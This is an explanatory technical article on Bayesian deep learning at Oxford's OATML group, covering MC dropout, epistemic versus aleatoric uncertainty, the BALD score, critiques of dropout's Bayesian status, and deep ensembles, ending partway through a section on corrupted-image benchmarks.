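# Bayesian deep learning and epistemic uncertainty as a safety programme at Oxford's OATML group

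## The Oxford group's argument and the terms it needs

Bayesian deep learning treats the internal numbers of a neural network as uncertain quantities and carries that uncertainty through to the network's predictions. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), in the university's Department of Computer Science, has used this approach to argue that a model is safer to deploy if its output includes a usable measure of the gaps in its knowledge. Yarin Gal, Professor of Machine Learning at Oxford, leads the group.

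Gal developed these ideas before the group existed, as a doctoral student of Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed how to get an uncertainty estimate from networks that engineers were already training with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), gathered this work into one framework and added a discussion of AI safety. He listed that discussion first among the new material when he announced the thesis in a blog post, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning (PhD Thesis)* (2016).

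In late 2026 OATML's website listed 30 people: Gal, five postdocs, 13 doctoral students and 11 associate members. A University of Oxford job advertisement, *Oxford AI Research Group Programme Manager* (2026), described research on the safety, security and reliability of models, with uncertainty quantification as one topic among several. *OATML at ICML 2026*, by Gal, Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), listed five papers for that July's International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper on "Bayesian last layers", which estimate uncertainty using a network's final layer, continues the Cambridge work most directly. Gal's invited talk on uncertainty in AI agents extends that work to newer systems. Gal became research director of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, according to OATML's *News*. His profile page, OATML's *Yarin Gal*, lists him as an adviser to the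 government's AI Security Institute.

### The dog-breed website

The thesis introduces the problem with a hypothetical website where users upload photographs of their dogs and a neural network names the breed. Then somebody uploads a photograph of a cat. The network was trained only on photographs of dogs, so the cat is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The website still names a breed, possibly with a very high score.

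The reason lies in how such a network produces its answer. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the numbers by which it multiplies at each step. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A classifier's last layer gives one raw score per class, and a function named softmax turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

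p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three breeds become probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. These always add up to one (apart from rounding), so all the probability goes to the three breeds and none is left for "this is not a dog".

Gal and Ghahramani called it erroneous to read the 0.94 as 94% confidence, and the thesis repeats their sketch of why. With two classes and all the training data in a narrow band, the fitted function separates the classes sensibly inside the band. Outside it, the function continues along its slope, and the gap between the two classes' scores keeps widening. A gap of 2 gives a softmax output of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. A point far from every training example therefore gets a probability of almost 1 with no data to support it.

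Many other functions would have fitted the training data about as well, but they diverge outside the band. Suppose half of them give a gap of 10 in favour of one class and half give a gap of 10 in favour of the other. Each function alone gives near-certainty, but their average probability is 50%, which much better describes what anyone could infer about that point. The technical core of Gal's proposal is to keep all the plausible functions and pass all their outputs through the softmax, whereas standard practice keeps a single function. The website would still name a breed for the cat, but it would attach a warning.

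### Three settings in which a warning could matter

This is a safety argument because a surrounding system can act on the warning. In what engineers now call selective prediction, the model answers only when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person or a fallback. The thesis works through three settings in which a trained model maps inputs to outputs and a wrong output can endanger people. Gal distinguished this sense of AI safety from work on "reward hacking", where a learning agent exploits flaws in its own training signal.

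One example is medical diagnosis, where a physician who prescribes treatment based on a scan relies partly on how sure the expert reading it seems. Even if the expert stays in charge, an automated cancer detector can bias them by making an unreasonable suggestion about a scan unlike anything in its training data. With a confidence measure, the expert would know when the detector is, in Gal's phrase, "essentially guessing at random". OATML still uses the words "guessing at random" when describing its tools.

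Driving is another example. A self-driving car often has a low-level component that labels the parts of a camera image and a higher-level one that applies rules to the labels, such as not steering left if there is a cyclist on the left. Errors in the labels therefore affect the decision. Gal cites the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. He argued that a component that measured its own uncertainty could have alerted the driver to take over the steering.

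The last setting is critical systems, such as post-office machines that sort letters by zip code, control systems in nuclear power plants, and high-frequency trading. With hand-written rules, developers can sometimes prove before deployment that a program behaves as they intended. Gal pointed out that machine-learning systems offer no such proof, so he proposed a check at run time, in which the system treats an uncertain output as a special case and sends the input to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model.

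Kendall and Gal (2017) made the argument more strongly in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They discussed the trailer crash alongside an image classifier that had labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and wrote that if both systems had assigned high uncertainty to these errors, they might have made better decisions and would likely have avoided disaster. Neither the paper nor the thesis tested an uncertainty-aware perception system on the trailer scene, and a warning also has to arrive early enough for a driver to act on it. The argument is sound as a conditional, in that handing over control prevents harm if the uncertainty estimate is reliably high where the model is wrong. Whether any method delivers such an estimate is an empirical question that needs more exact terms than "confidence".

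### Prior, posterior and the Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. Gal traced the idea to Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, so the Cambridge work revived it for much larger networks.

The construction starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before the network has seen any data. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that a network with given weights would assign to the observed labels. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the training data. With ω for the weights and D for the data:

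p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) p(ω) / p(D)

Settings of the weights that explain the data well gain probability, and settings that explain them badly lose it. Where the data leave many settings about equally plausible, the posterior stays broad. To predict a label y for a new input x, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

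p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

In practice, researchers draw several sets of weights from the posterior, run the input through each resulting network and average the softmax outputs. These networks are called "sampled models" below.

Nobody can compute the term p(D) exactly for a network of useful size, because it requires adding up the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. Researchers therefore use approximate inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution they can compute. The quality of every uncertainty estimate from such a network depends on how well that distribution approximates the posterior.

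### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the posterior is broad or because the world is noisy, and the literature distinguishes the two. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge. Many authors, including Gal, also call it "model uncertainty". Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a dice player) is uncertainty due to noise or ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrated aleatoric uncertainty with coin flips. A model trained on a million flips of a fair coin should still predict heads with probability one half, which is the best prediction available.

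Kendall and Gal trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and mapped its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and on objects far from the camera, where the image is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one failure case, the network missed a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty was high across it but aleatoric uncertainty was not.

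They drew a conclusion that cuts two ways for the safety argument. With the very large datasets common in computer vision, most epistemic uncertainty disappears, so modelling the aleatoric part is usually more effective. But aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. The cat on the dog website is an epistemic problem, and so is the unfamiliar scan. The kind of uncertainty that contributes least on ordinary inputs is the kind that the thesis's examples mostly depend on. (The trailer is less clear-cut. A white surface against a bright sky may be an ambiguous image as much as an unfamiliar one.)

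Textbooks often call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", on the grounds that more data reduces only the first. Gal was wary of these labels in 2016 because a more precise instrument also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. The objection has since grown into a wider dispute, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicates.

### Splitting the total into two parts

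For classification there is a standard formula that separates the two. It rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, one multiplies each class's probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H(p) = − Σ p(class) log p(class)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

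Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy reverses the order of the steps: take the entropy of each sampled model's prediction separately, then average. It measures the uncertainty that remains inside the individual models, and so stands for the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the BALD score, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification:

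predictive entropy = BALD score + expected entropy

Another Cambridge group that included Ghahramani coined the name "Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement". In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) scored inputs to choose which examples were most worth labelling. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, which can only happen if those predictions disagree.

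The BALD score is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, or how much we would learn about the weights, on average, from seeing the true label. Smith and Gal treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because, if the data have already determined the weights that matter for an input, we would learn almost nothing new about them from its label. Houlsby and colleagues used the symmetry of mutual information to make the score easier to compute. Measuring directly how much a label would narrow the posterior requires entropies over a huge space of parameters, whereas the equivalent formula above requires only entropies over the few possible labels.

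A classifier with two classes, dog and cat, illustrates the formula. Suppose every sampled model assigns 50% to each class. The average prediction is 50/50, so the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the difference, which is the BALD score, is zero. Now suppose half the models assign 99% to dog and 1% to cat, and the other half assign the reverse. The average prediction is again 50/50 and the predictive entropy is again 0.693 nats, but each model's own entropy is only 0.056 nats, so the BALD score is 0.637. The average prediction is the same in both cases, but only in the second does the uncertainty come mostly from disagreement between the models.

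| Predictions of the sampled models (dog/cat) | Total: predictive entropy | Aleatoric: expected entropy | Epistemic: BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 80/20, half 20/80 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

For a numerical output, variances replace entropies. Kendall and Gal calculate the total uncertainty by adding two parts. The epistemic part is the variance of the sampled models' predictions, and the aleatoric part is the average of the noise variances that the models estimate. If half the models predict that an object is 10 metres away and half predict 14, and each estimates a noise variance of 1, the epistemic part is 4, the aleatoric part is 1 and the total is 5.

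Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in practice because they call for different responses. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Its predictive entropy is high, so an alarm based only on total uncertainty would go off, even though the digit is an ordinary but ambiguous input. Its BALD score stays low. More labelled examples would not settle which digit the writer meant, but they would help a great deal with a cat on a dog website.

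Entropy is never negative, so the BALD score can never exceed the predictive entropy. Measured epistemic uncertainty must therefore be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident, and this limit matters for safety. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it with high confidence. Smith and Gal noted that pushing the wrong class towards certainty in this way lowers both measures. The same holds for errors that no attacker caused. If every sampled model gives the cat a 99% chance of being a dog, the result is the top row of the table, as it is for a clear photograph of a dog. The score measures disagreement between the sampled models, so it detects ignorance only where ignorance makes them disagree. In theory, an exact posterior over a flexible enough network should produce such disagreement far from the data, but an approximate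 posterior may not.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers mostly judge uncertainty estimates by two properties, and an estimate can have either one without the other.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Gal acknowledged that the uncertainty estimates in his thesis were not calibrated, and that their scale could differ between models and datasets. For example, suppose a test point has a predictive standard deviation of 5. If nearly all the points in a held-out validation set have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, the model is very uncertain about the test point. If most of them lie between 10 and 15, it is confident. Gal's solution was to rank each new value against those of the validation set.

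The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the score is an uncertainty estimate, the positive cases are typically the model's errors or the out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose a model makes three errors, with uncertainties of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and gives two correct answers, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.1. The error has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

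Doubling every uncertainty in that example would leave the AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on order, but doubling a set of calibrated probabilities would make them miscalibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check. The rule for handing cases to a person determines which property matters more. A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a radiologist needs only a good ranking. If it wants to send every scan with more than a 5% chance of error, it needs calibration as well.

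## Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

In 2015 most ways of approximating a posterior over a network's weights were computationally demanding. A common one stored a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubled the number of parameters, and training took longer. Gal and Ghahramani proposed a method that adds no parameters and requires no change to training, provided the network already uses dropout.

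### Ordinary dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting, which happens when a network fits the accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout randomly keeps each unit (a number that one layer passes to the next) with probability p and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of this thinned network, so no unit can depend on another particular unit being present. After training, engineers normally turn the randomness off and multiply the weights by p, so that each layer receives about the same total input as during training. The finished network then gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

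Engineers often combine dropout with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a network that predicts a number, training then minimises

dropout loss = (1/N) Σ ½(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ (weight)²

Here N is the number of training examples, ŷ is the thinned network's prediction for an example with true value y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### From the dropout loss to a posterior

Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that carry its output forward. The randomness can therefore be moved from the units to the weights. If M is a layer's trained weight matrix, with one column for each incoming unit, the matrix that dropout actually uses is

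W = M · diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Multiplying M by diag(z) sets to zero the columns of M whose entry in z is 0. Every draw of z gives a different W, so M and p define a probability distribution over weights, written q(ω). Gal and Ghahramani used q as an approximation to the posterior.

Variational inference is a standard way of fitting such an approximation. It picks the member of a family of distributions with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. This divergence contains the term p(D) that nobody can compute, but p(D) is the same for every q and drops out of the comparison. What remains to be minimised is

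−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The integral is small when weights drawn from q explain the labels well, and the KL term is small when q stays close to the prior.

The integral splits into one piece per training example, and Gal and Ghahramani estimated each piece with a single random draw of the weights. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average. Drawing weights from q means drawing a fresh z, which dropout training already does for every example. If the labels have Gaussian noise with precision τ (one divided by the noise variance), the estimate for each example is τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant.

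That leaves the KL term. For a Gaussian prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximated it in their appendix as (p l²/2) Σ M², plus terms that do not depend on M. The "length-scale" l expresses a prior belief about smoothness, and a large l favours small weights and smooth functions. Adding the two parts and dividing by τN gives

(1/N) Σ ½(y − ŷ)² + (p l² / 2τN) Σ M²

This is the dropout loss with λ = p l² / (2τN). Training with dropout and weight decay is therefore a form of variational inference. The same argument works for classification, with the softmax loss in place of the squared error.

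Gal and Ghahramani stated the result for a deep Gaussian process rather than a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A deep Gaussian process stacks several of these in layers. Gal's later papers apply the argument directly to the posterior of a Bayesian neural network.

### Getting an uncertainty estimate

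MC dropout means leaving dropout on at test time and treating the spread of repeated predictions as uncertainty. (MC stands for Monte Carlo, the general name for estimation by random draws.) The user runs the same input through the network T times with a new z each time. The average of the T outputs is the prediction. For a numerical output, the variance of the prediction is the sample variance of the T outputs plus the inverse precision 1/τ, and rearranging the formula for λ gives the precision:

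τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Suppose p is 0.9, l is 1, λ is 0.0001 and there are 1,000 training examples. Then τ is 4.5 and the noise variance, which is the aleatoric part, is 0.22. If four passes return 9, 10, 10 and 11, their variance, which is the epistemic part, is 0.5. The total variance is 0.72.

The formula for τ calculates the noise level implied by the user's choice of weight decay, rather than measuring the noise directly. Doubling the size of the dataset while keeping every other setting fixed therefore doubles the implied noise variance. In their benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that worked best on held-out data, then used the formula to set the weight decay.

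For classification, the T passes are the "sampled models" of the previous section, so the user averages their softmax outputs and computes the predictive entropy or the BALD score. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel.

### The original experiments

The first test used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and had them extrapolate. None of them reproduced the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, ordinary dropout gave a senseless value with high confidence. MC dropout on the same network also gave a wrong value, but with a wide band of uncertainty similar to that of a Gaussian process fitted for comparison.

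The width of that band depended heavily on the network's activation function, the non-linear step applied to each unit. Uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data when the network used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. It stayed bounded with the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off, and the plot had to show eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. Choosing an activation function for speed or accuracy therefore also affects how the uncertainty behaves far from the data.

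For classification, they trained a small image network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and showed it twelve images of a progressively rotated 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Across 100 passes, the softmax outputs for the middle images ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have returned a confident 5. The dog-breed website would need this kind of variation across passes, but the experiment showed it on only one digit, which the experimenters chose.

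In more systematic regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout on ten public datasets with an older variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, a method designed for Bayesian neural networks. They scored each method by its typical error and by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true values. Log-likelihood penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the lowest or joint-lowest error on nine.

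Some of the margins were small. On the Boston Housing data, dropout had an average test log-likelihood of −2.46, compared with −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the older variational method. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the experiment without dropout, the network still scored −2.59. Most of dropout's score on that dataset therefore came from accurate predictions and a well-chosen constant noise level, and the spread between passes added little. Average log-likelihood on ordinary test points is also weak evidence of how the method handles the unfamiliar inputs that matter most for safety.

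The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated agent moved around a plane, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. The usual strategy, "epsilon-greedy", makes a fixed share of moves at random and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Gal and Ghahramani instead ran one dropout pass before each move and chose the action with the highest predicted value, so the agent explored more where predictions varied more between passes. After an initial period of random moves, this agent earned an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while epsilon-greedy took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to the remaining randomness in its choices.

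### Learning the noise along with the model

A single τ for the whole dataset implies that every input is equally noisy, which is plainly false of photographs. A camera image of a featureless wall contains much less information about distance than one with strong texture and converging lines. Kendall and Gal therefore gave their vision network a second output, an estimate σ² of the noise variance for each pixel, and kept dropout for the epistemic part. For a numerical target such as distance, the loss per pixel is

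(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The network learns noise levels through the loss, so no one has to label the training images with them. If the prediction for a pixel is off by 2, raising the predicted noise variance σ² from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2. Raising σ² further to 100 brings the loss back up to 2.3, because the logarithm penalises excess variance. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, which is 4 here.

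Dividing by σ² also means that pixels with high predicted noise, including mislabelled ones, have less influence on training. Kendall and Gal called this "loss attenuation". For classification, they added Gaussian noise of a learned size to the raw scores before the softmax. Sampling this noise takes little computation, since the part of the network that needs the most computation runs only once.

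They reported accuracy 1–3% above non-Bayesian baselines and attributed the gain to attenuation, which belongs to the aleatoric half of the model. The popular combined method thus owed its headline improvement mainly to something other than dropout. The dropout half was there to flag inputs unlike the training data, which it can do only if its spread really tracks a lack of data. (Other researchers later disputed the definitions themselves.)

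### A spread that need not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulates, but Ian Osband, then a researcher at DeepMind, objected that dropout's spread need not. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that if the dropout rate is fixed, copying every training example any number of times leaves the fitted dropout distribution unchanged. They admitted the lemma was "somewhat contrived", but it means that an agent relying on dropout is as uncertain after seeing the same data a million times as after seeing it once.

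A model with one weight shows why. Let the true slope be 1, let every input be 1, and suppose the labels average exactly 1. The keep probability is 0.9 and there is no weight decay. The model predicts m when dropout keeps the weight and 0 when it does not, so apart from a constant for label noise the expected squared error is

0.9 (1 − m)² + 0.1 (1 − 0)²

Training can only affect the part containing m, and the best choice is m = 1. The weight is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data would not change either value.

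For comparison, the exact posterior with a standard Gaussian prior and noise of variance 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), which is 0.30 for ten points and 0.0003 for ten million. Dropout happens to be right at ten points but is about a thousand times too uncertain at ten million. If we restore the prior, m becomes N/(N + 1) by the formula Gal derived for linear models in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis. Dropout's standard deviation then even rises slightly as data accumulates, from 0.27 at ten points towards 0.3.

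In a real network, many units can carry the same input. If 100 units do so, each with its own weight, the random omissions mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the output falls to about 0.03. But that reduction comes from the width of the network, and it is also the same whether there are ten data points or ten million.

Osband and colleagues raised a separate problem for reinforcement learning. Suppose a state always leads, without reward, to another state whose value is uncertain. The values of the two states should be equally uncertain. But training the first state's estimate by squared error against the second's pulls it to the average of the second's possible values and leaves it with no uncertainty. This failure occurs even with exact inference, so improving dropout would not fix it. It affects the kind of agent Gal and Ghahramani tested, and that agent's early success on one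 simple task is weak evidence against the problem.

### Disputes over the mathematics

Other critics asked whether MC dropout counts as Bayesian inference at all. The weak point in the derivation is the KL term. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a continuous prior or posterior gives zero probability, so the KL divergence is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian, noted that the divergence tends to infinity as the Gaussians narrow, and treated the diverging term as a large constant.

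In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) examined this repair and a version from Gal's thesis that divides the space of weights into a fine grid. Ghahramani was checking his own earlier work. They proved that both repairs lead to the same objective once a constant that grows without limit is subtracted. They named this objective the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights match those of the original objective, so training with either one produces the same network.

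The quasi-KL objective does not provide the lower bound on log p(D) that researchers can use in ordinary variational inference to compare priors and other settings. Hron and colleagues suggested that the lack of this bound may be why users of dropout have to choose such settings by trial on held-out data. They left open whether minimising the objective yields a sensible approximation to the posterior.

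In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". They were writing for medical imaging, where it had become a default. In one test they fitted a model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of those weights, and none was the true one, so dropout assigned the true model probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout and between 0.8 and 4.2 for a range of Gaussian approximations.

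A thousand draws from the exact posterior would also miss the true weights and receive the same infinite score, yet their predictions would be excellent, so the score is not a strong objection. A stronger objection is that the design of dropout determines the pattern of the 1,024 settings. Each consists of the trained weights with some replaced by zero, so the pattern would look much the same whatever the data had left undetermined. Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed instead that dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, and then never updates that belief from the data.

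### Gaps in the data

Even without a rigorous derivation, MC dropout may satisfy users if the spread of its predictions widens in the right places. But Foong and colleagues (2019) proved that, on some simple datasets, MC dropout in a ReLU network with a single hidden layer cannot both fit two well-separated clusters of points confidently and be more uncertain between them. Deeper networks can in principle represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, but training may not find the right one.

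Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this with two hidden layers. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a dropout network with 32 units per layer and a dropout rate of 0.15, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled from the posterior using a slower, more exact method. The Gaussian process and the sampled network became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's variance stayed roughly constant everywhere, and repeating the experiment from different random starts did not change that.

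They found the same in two dimensions, where the true surface had ripples inside a circle that contained no training data. Dropout's predictions there were badly wrong, and its variance was no higher than elsewhere. A system that hands uncertain cases to a person would have been no more likely to hand over these cases than any others.

These results seem to contradict the Mauna Loa experiment, in which dropout's uncertainty did grow away from the data. The one-weight model suggests how both could be true. Its standard deviation at an input x is 0.3 times the size of x, so it grows with distance from zero, wherever the training examples are, and is smallest at zero even if no example was near it. If ReLU networks behave partly like this, their uncertainty will look sensible far beyond the data but be too low in a gap near zero. Neither group tested that explanation.

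### Learning the dropout rate

Gal had accepted the main point about shrinkage before Osband and colleagues published their lemma. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, observed that with a fixed dropout rate a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them very far and still fit the data. They called this a "degeneracy" and solved it by learning the rate from the data, separately for each layer.

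Write r for the dropout rate, the probability of switching a unit off. When r can vary, the KL term contains a part that training with a fixed rate could ignore:

−(K/N) H(r), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

K is the number of units feeding the layer. H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half, and more strongly in wide layers. The term weakens as N grows, while the need to fit the data pushes the rate towards zero. For linear models, Gal proved in *Deep Insights* that the best rate in the limit of unlimited data is exactly zero, so the distribution collapses to a point, as it should.

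Training adjusts settings by following gradients, and an on-or-off draw has no gradient with respect to its probability. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth imitation, the Concrete distribution:

d = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. When t is small, say 0.1, d is nearly always close to 1 (unit off) or 0 (unit on), but a small change in r now produces a small change in d. The code takes about 20 lines.

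In a test on data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The rates should fall with more data, but this drop is modest. In the thesis version of the experiment, the same thousandfold increase in data reduced the epistemic standard deviation only from about 1.1 to about 0.6, whereas it would reduce the uncertainty of an ordinary straight-line fit by a factor of about 30. Osband and colleagues acknowledged that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but pointed out that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves.

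Learning the dropout rate can also go wrong. In *Deep Insights*, Gal compared the variational objective with log-likelihood on held-out data across a range of rates. The two agreed at one assumed noise level, but at another, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, even though no dropout predicted the held-out data better. The disagreement disappeared with a thousand times more data. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) mentions the simpler option of adjusting the rate after training so that the uncertainties fit a held-out dataset. This can correct a spread that is too narrow overall, but there is no obvious way for it to widen a flat spread within a gap in the training data, particularly if the held-out data has the same gap.

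### Ranking inputs, and the size of the tests

A more pragmatic reply is that dropout doesn't need to approximate the posterior faithfully to be useful. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis supervised by Gal, Farquhar (2022) argued that every practical method departs from exact Bayesian inference and that we cannot determine which departure is better by appealing to principle. He proposed judging an approximation by how useful its outputs are in decisions that depend on uncertainty, such as choosing which data to label.

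This reply works well against some of the criticisms. A hospital that needs only a good ranking of its scans can tolerate a spread ten times too large for every scan, or an undefined KL term. The reply does not help an agent that must decide when to stop exploring, because the agent needs the spread to shrink over time. It also does not answer the results of Djupskås and colleagues. If the variance is the same in the gap as it is among the data, ranking inputs by variance cannot show which ones are unfamiliar.

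A defender of dropout can object that the networks in those tests were too small. Gal advised using networks with far more parameters than the task needs, since they can fit the data in more ways and those fits disagree more away from the data. Thirty-two units per layer is far smaller than he recommended, and Djupskås and colleagues wrote that fully rejecting the method would take further experiments. But much of the original evidence for dropout was also small in scale. The regression benchmarks used a single hidden layer, usually of 50 units, and the Mauna Loa result rests on one curve. Toy problems are also useful because the right answer is known. If a method misses a visible gap in one dimension, it needs positive evidence before anyone relies on it for a medical scan with thousands of dimensions.

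Djupskås and colleagues restored the missing uncertainty by pooling the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starts. The combined spread widened in the gap because the networks' predictions differed most where they had no data. The pooled predictions matched the Gaussian process even more closely when they trained the networks without dropout.

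## Ensembles and better approximations to the posterior

In Djupskås and colleagues' experiments, pooling several networks restored the missing uncertainty. This method, called a deep ensemble, trains the networks from different random starts and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Its inventors did not derive it from Bayes' theorem, which makes it an awkward rival for OATML's programme. If a closer approximation to the posterior gives safer uncertainty, methods that aim at the posterior should outperform deep ensembles.

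### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended training five networks on the whole dataset, each with different random initial weights and a different random ordering of the examples. The loss has many separate minima, so the networks end up as different functions that all fit the data. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make ensemble members differ, made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks need a lot of data. To make a prediction, the user averages the networks' softmax outputs. The trained networks also serve as the "sampled models" in the formulas for predictive entropy and the BALD score.

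On the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, the ensemble had a better average log-likelihood than MC dropout on eight but also a larger typical error on eight, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the ensemble because its networks learned a separate noise variance for every input, whereas the dropout results used a single noise level per dataset. Some of the gain in log-likelihood therefore came from better aleatoric estimates and not from disagreement between the networks.

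The image results were clearer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five together 19.1% and ten 18.7%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the dog-breed website example. They trained networks only on ImageNet's dogs and then tested them on its other photographs. The uncertainty estimates on these unfamiliar photographs improved as they added networks.

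They called the method non-Bayesian and argued that this might be an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble keeps averaging however much data there is, which helps if no single network is right.

### Ensembles on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the comparison that established ensembles as the method others had to outperform. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Among other measures, they used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. An error of 0.10 means stated confidence is off by ten percentage points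 on average.

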